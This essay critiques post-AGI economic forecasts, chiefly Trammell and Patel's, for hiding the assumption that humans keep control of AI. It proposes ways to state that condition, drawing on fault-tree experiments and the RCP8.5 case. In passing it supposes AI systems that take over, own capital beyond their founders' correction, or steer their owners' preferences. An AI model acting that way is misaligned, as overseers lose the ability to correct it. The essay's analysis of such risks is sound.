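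Trammell and Patel think it should be possible for ordinary people to keep political power after their labor has lost its value, because a group that can cause enough destruction can demand a say even when nobody needs its work. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that people's share of useful military strength would also fall to zero, and that threats would stop working. Trammell and Patel discussed how power might shift between rich and poor humans, but Mowshowitz wanted them to discuss how it might shift from humans to machines.

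### Narrow models and broad claims

Kulveit does not object to narrow models as such. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he describes economic modeling as reducing a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks the math is usually right and the hard part is deciding what to keep.

Kulveit accepts two ways of doing this for a world with AGI. An economist can broaden her view and follow every consideration that might reverse the result, even if they take her from property to government to military technology. He considers this necessary for forecasts and policy recommendations. She can also narrow her view, build a model that is valid in one area, and work hard to mark where it does and doesn't apply. He objects to presenting the narrow kind of analysis as the broad kind. Economists rarely do this openly. The paper states the assumptions, but the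 blog posts and tweets about it omit them and spread much further.

By this standard, a narrow model can't support Trammell and Patel's call for a global tax on capital, however clearly they state its assumptions. This seems right, because a finding can be limited to futures where those assumptions hold, but a government that passes the tax will have it in other futures too.

To show how much narrow models leave out, Kulveit imagines an analysis that depends on ten considerations, each of which could reverse the result. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, he says, the analysis holds in 0.6% of possible worlds. This figure (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006) assumes that the ten considerations are independent.

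They probably aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that AI develops in a way that suits existing institutions. If it does, each premise holds with probability 95%, independently of the others, and if it doesn't, each holds with probability 25%. Every premise still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is

0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.25^10 ≈ 30%

which is about fifty times Kulveit's figure. The ten probabilities of 60% are compatible with almost anything:

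| How the ten premises are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| They conflict as much as possible | 0% |
| They are independent | 0.6% |
| They share a cause, as in the example above | 30% |
| They always hold or fail together | 60% |

Human control is a plausible shared cause of the premises on Mowshowitz's list. People who can correct or stop their AI systems are more likely to survive, keep owning capital and have a government that collects taxes.

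Some assumptions make each other less likely, as Kulveit also points out. Many economists argue that people will keep their jobs because even a superior machine should spend its time on whatever it does best and leave the rest to humans. This argument requires the machine's time to be scarce. But if a company can simply start another copy, a human worker competes with the cost of running that copy, and her wage might fall to a ten-thousandth of the legal minimum. The assumptions that AI is cheap to copy and that its time is scarce therefore rarely hold together. If two assumptions each have a 60% chance of holding, both hold 36% of the time when they are independent, but possibly as little as 20% of the time when each makes the other less likely.

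The 0.6% is also the chance that every premise is right, which is lower than the chance that the conclusion is right. If a mistaken premise overturned the conclusion only half the time, the conclusion would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of surviving all ten. So the example is a fair warning about stacking assumptions, but not a sound way to grade a particular essay. Kulveit gave a separate estimate of roughly 1% for Trammell and Patel's essay. He rated the central assumptions of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, at about 0.1%.

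### Would one sentence be enough?

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that Kulveit had given no clear example of a model whose conclusions fail. The commenter didn't see why a forecast of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, should depend on whether AI systems also consume things. Kulveit pointed to a critique of Trammell and Patel by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and endorsed six of its points. The commenter thought the six came down to two worries, that AI might be misaligned and that laws, markets and democracy might break down. The commenter therefore suggested that Trammell add a disclaimer saying he assumes a great solution to alignment and the survival of current institutions, and thought it unnecessary to list ten assumptions.

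Kulveit answered that in a debate about who gets what, an author also has to say whom or what the AI is aligned to. He imagined a wealthy philanthropist who sets up an "Ultimate Foundation for Scientific Progress". AI systems run it, keep the patents and reinvest the income, and no humans are involved because they would be less reliable guardians. The founder may later change his mind, but he can no longer do anything about it. None of the income reaches a human, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone.

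This example is closer to Trammell and Patel's argument than it may look. They expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly, and they note that AI systems may be much better than people at keeping such commitments. If they are right, Kulveit's foundation is the sort of institution whose share would grow.

The reader conceded that whom AI is aligned to is a complicated question, but still thought that AI systems could invest on people's behalf. That would need only fairly minimal alignment, enough to make the AI hand over the money it earns. This is a good answer for an ordinary investor with an AI adviser, but not for the foundation, which has nobody to hand the money to.

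A single sentence can cover both cases if it specifies who gives the orders. "We assume that AI systems act for living human owners, who receive the income and can replace the systems" rules out Kulveit's foundation, while "We assume that alignment is solved" does not. If control really is a shared cause, the longer sentence also covers much of what the other eight or nine disclaimers would cover. In the example with ten premises, a reader who learns that AI has developed in the favorable way should raise the chance that all ten hold from 30% to 60%.

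Even this sentence doesn't rule out AI shaping what people want. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. The child has her own wishes, but her parents can change most of them, often just by explaining what would happen or showing her something new. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make all investment decisions eventually. An owner with such advisers could give every order and receive every dollar while the advisers largely determined what she wanted. An author who needs to exclude this has to add that people form their preferences without much steering by AI, which is a lot to assume for a whole century.

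Another commenter, with a master's degree in economics, saw no point in modeling an economy where AI systems own property and can easily rewrite human preferences, because nobody would be left to use the results. That may be true of economists in such a world, but ministers read these studies now, when their decisions can still affect whether that world comes about.

Economists may have professional reasons to stay silent about control. In the same discussion, an economist who works on transformative AI wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to play it safe, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish. But economists can state the assumption briefly without using an unfamiliar model. Kulveit's main example of an economist who avoids the mistake is Anton Korinek. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek divides the subject into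 "the good" (growth), "the bad" (lost jobs and inequality) and "the ugly" (AI risks and alignment). He tells the audience that he unfortunately has little to say about the third, but he includes it anyway.

### Readers and the missing branches

Whether a brief mention works depends on how readers treat what an author leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, tested this with a diagram of the kind engineers use to sort the ways a machine can fail. The full diagram showed why a car might not start and had seven main branches: battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People looked at it, imagined 100 cases in which a car failed to start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

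Other groups saw a diagram with three branches missing. One version left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted those causes under "all other problems". Among people with no special knowledge of cars, those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of cases there. Those who saw the shortened one should have put 46.8% there, but they put 14%. They spread most of the missing cases over the remaining branches.

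Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure was still only about half of what it should have been. They knew that cars have ignition systems, yet the diagram still affected their estimates.

*Fault Trees* also reports that adding detail to the diagram made little difference to people's estimates, but that people judged a problem to be more important when the psychologists split its branch into two. So a general caveat such as "other risks exist" probably has little effect on readers, while a separate line for loss of control should have more. Three separate lines, for a takeover, a serious accident and a gradual loss through overreliance, would probably have more still. An author could abuse this by listing a dozen frightening variations, so she should split the excluded case only where the parts would affect her reader's decision differently.

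*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three explanations for why people underestimate the missing branches: they may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or find the experimenters' cover story hard to believe. Failure to think of the causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and uncertainty about the branches sometimes made the problem worse. That uncertainty partly excuses the readers, since someone who files a faulty ignition under "other engine problems" hasn't forgotten it.

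None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, whose readers might do better or worse. They might do better because loss of control is in the news, so it comes to mind more easily than a worn-out starter. The American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put the chance at 33% without being shown a diagram. But the psychologists gave people a line for "all other problems" and asked them to fill it in, whereas a typical growth forecast has no such line. Even with that line, the novices moved only about a sixth of the missing cases to the right place (6.2 of 39 percentage points). If readers of a growth forecast did as badly, someone who would say 20% when asked directly about losing control would use the forecast as if the chance were about 3%.

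### How a high-emissions scenario became "business as usual"

Climate scientists distinguish carefully between projections and predictions, but people still misread one of their best-known scenarios. RCP8.5 is a greenhouse gas scenario in which the world burns a lot of fossil fuel until 2100. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), researchers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific papers and popular writing widely described it as "business as usual". Readers who see that label will naturally take the scenario as a forecast of what happens if nothing changes.

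In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. In one immediate reply, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientist Michael Mann noted that Hausfather had made a similar argument a month earlier, when he put the warming from business as usual at about 3°C instead of the usual 3–5°C. The founder of the institute that published the earlier piece had then relied on it in a *Wall Street Journal* article that was highly dismissive of the need to cut emissions fast. So people could misuse the correction as easily as the original label.

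Researchers also dispute how wrong the label was. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that total CO2 emissions up to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They considered it the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies, and a useful tool for measuring physical risk. A scenario can be a good guide to 2050 but a poor one to 2100, so an author should give the date until which she expects her condition to hold.

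In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) had no objection to dropping the term "business as usual", as the last report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already suggested, but he didn't find the change "very substantive". That is fair for a climate modeler, because a new label doesn't change any projection. The label matters more to people who hear about a study without reading it, as many do with a ministry's forecast.

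The same could happen to an AI forecast that assumes control and is labeled the "baseline". While a city that takes RCP8.5 for a forecast may build its sea wall too high, a government that takes a controlled future for a forecast is likely to spend too little on keeping control. "Controlled case" would be a safer name than "baseline" or "central scenario" because it is hard to quote the name without also stating the condition.

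### Writing the condition

An author can tell readers what they need in four steps:

1. Put the condition in the sentence that contains the main finding.
2. Say which meaning of control she holds fixed, and why.
3. Name who studies the excluded case.
4. List the conclusions that would reverse if people lost control.

The six words "If people keep control of AI" fit into an abstract, a chart title or a press release. They should come at the start of the sentence, where someone shortening the text is less likely to cut them. The author should write the press release and the social media post herself, or at least check them. The institute behind the 2026 security survey garbled its own median in a press release, so she can't count on a communications office to preserve a condition that appears only on page 40.

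The second step needs two or three sentences. The author should say whether "control" means that alignment is easy, that enough people work on safety, or that people keep control in the end for whatever reason. She should also say how bad a failure she rules out, until what year, and who gives the AI systems their orders. If she imposes control without changing her other inputs, she should say that too.

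She should give a reason that a reader could dispute, such as "We expect people to keep control, with a probability of about 90%" or "The choice between these two programs doesn't affect the risk". "Loss of control is outside the scope of this study" only repeats that she left it out. If she doubts that people will keep control, she can say so, as the Canadian scenarios do, and still publish a useful result.

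For the third step, she should give the title and date of a study she has read, so that she knows it exists. Britain's planners relied for years on a SARS plan that probably never existed. If she finds no study that covers the same period and the same level of AI, she should say that nobody seems to have studied this case, which a minister may find more useful than a more precise growth rate.

The list of reversals belongs directly before the recommendations. It will often be short and sometimes empty. A comparison of two ways to teach fractions with AI tutors needs no list and probably no statement. Someone who writes a plan to speed up autonomous agents may find that her first recommendation is on the list. She should then reconsider whether a study that assumes control can support it.

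### One headline, rewritten

Trammell and Patel's main claim shows what this would look like in practice. They write that unless governments adopt a steep global tax on capital, nearly everything will "eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" at the time AI becomes able to replace labor fully, or to their heirs. A version that includes the condition might read:

> If AI systems keep serving living human owners, who can still correct or replace them, and courts keep protecting those owners' property, then full automation without a steep global tax on capital will eventually leave almost everything to the people who are richest when automation arrives, or to their heirs.

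A short note could follow it:

> We assume, rather than predict, that people keep control of AI throughout the process, for whatever reason, so that we can study how wealth would spread among humans. Joe Carlsmith and others have written about how people could lose control. Jan Kulveit asks what AI systems might come to own, but gives no estimate. If people lost control, capital would still earn almost all income, but humans might own little of that capital. Two of our suggestions could then do harm: taxing consumption instead of capital, and putting family wealth in trusts that nobody can change.

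The note separates the conclusions that depend on humans keeping control of AI from those that don't. Trammell and Patel's case against Piketty's account of the past doesn't depend on AI. If humans lost control, the claim about heirs would fail, but their claim that almost all income will go to capital would probably still hold, as the commenter argued, because it depends on what machines can do and not on who owns them.

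Trammell and Patel raise a consumption tax as an alternative in a note for economists, added on January 3. In their model, a flat tax on consumption that the government pays back in equal amounts causes no inefficiency. But Mowshowitz points out that AI systems don't consume in the ordinary sense. If they owned capital and reinvested all their income, they would pay nothing while humans paid tax on everything they bought, and the AI systems' share of wealth would grow faster. Trammell and Patel's main proposal, a tax on capital, would at least apply in principle to AI systems that owned capital, if somebody could make them pay.

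The trusts come from their advice that anyone who wants to own a large share of the future should save almost everything and "try hard to tie your hands and the hands of your inheritors". These restrictions protect a fortune from a spendthrift grandchild. If an AI system manages the trust and the system's aims turn out to be wrong, they also prevent the grandchild from dismissing it.

The new headline is longer and duller than the original, and fewer people would have shared it. For a popular essay, Trammell and Patel could reasonably have used a shorter one, such as "Piketty is probably right about a future in which people control AI". Neither version would satisfy Mowshowitz, who objects to the question itself. But readers who share his view could stop after the first clause, and other readers would know they were accepting an assumption about human control.

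### A reviewer's checklist

Kulveit ends his essay with four questions for economists who model the future: whether AIs are agents, how the model treats their consumption, whether they own capital, and what system of government would fit that economy. A reviewer can ask these of any study. Trammell and Patel answer them partly by implication. In their scenario, AIs run businesses but belong to people, consume nothing for themselves and seem to own nothing. Democracy survives if people work to preserve it.

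The table adds these questions to the other signs that a condition is open or hidden.

| What to check | Open condition | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Control appears in the same sentence as the number | The number stands alone |
| Name of the main scenario | "Controlled case" or similar | "Baseline" or "business as usual", with no explanation |
| Meaning of control | Who controls which systems, until when, and which failures the author rules out | "AI is safe" or "alignment is solved" |
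| Reason for fixing it | One that a reader could dispute | "Outside the scope", or none |
| Role of AI systems | The author says whether they can own, spend and decide | Words such as "owner" and "capital" settle it silently |
| Other inputs | Speed, adoption and cost fit a world under control | General forecasts, without adjustment or comment |
| Excluded case | A named study with matching dates and capabilities | The name of an institute, or nothing |
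| Recommendations | A list of those that would reverse | Advice that affects the risk, with no mention of it |
| Press release and charts | The condition is still there | The condition has disappeared |

Few studies will do well on every row, but missing some doesn't necessarily bias the result. To check for bias, the reviewer can suppose that people have somewhat less control over AI than the author assumed, and note which way each main conclusion shifts. If a study recommends faster adoption, lighter rules and a smaller safety budget, all three would look worse, so the omission favors one side of the decision. If a study compares two retraining programs, both would probably lose some value, but their order would stay the same.

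Trammell and Patel's essay falls between these two cases. With weaker control, people would own less than the headline implies, and the advice to lock up family fortunes would become riskier. A tax on capital might become more urgent, or it might become impossible to collect, so omitting the condition doesn't clearly favor either side of their main policy question. A reviewer could therefore ask them to rewrite the headline and add the note without asking them to withdraw the tax proposal. If they wanted a government to act on the proposal, the reviewer should also ask for a second analysis in which AI systems own some of the capital.
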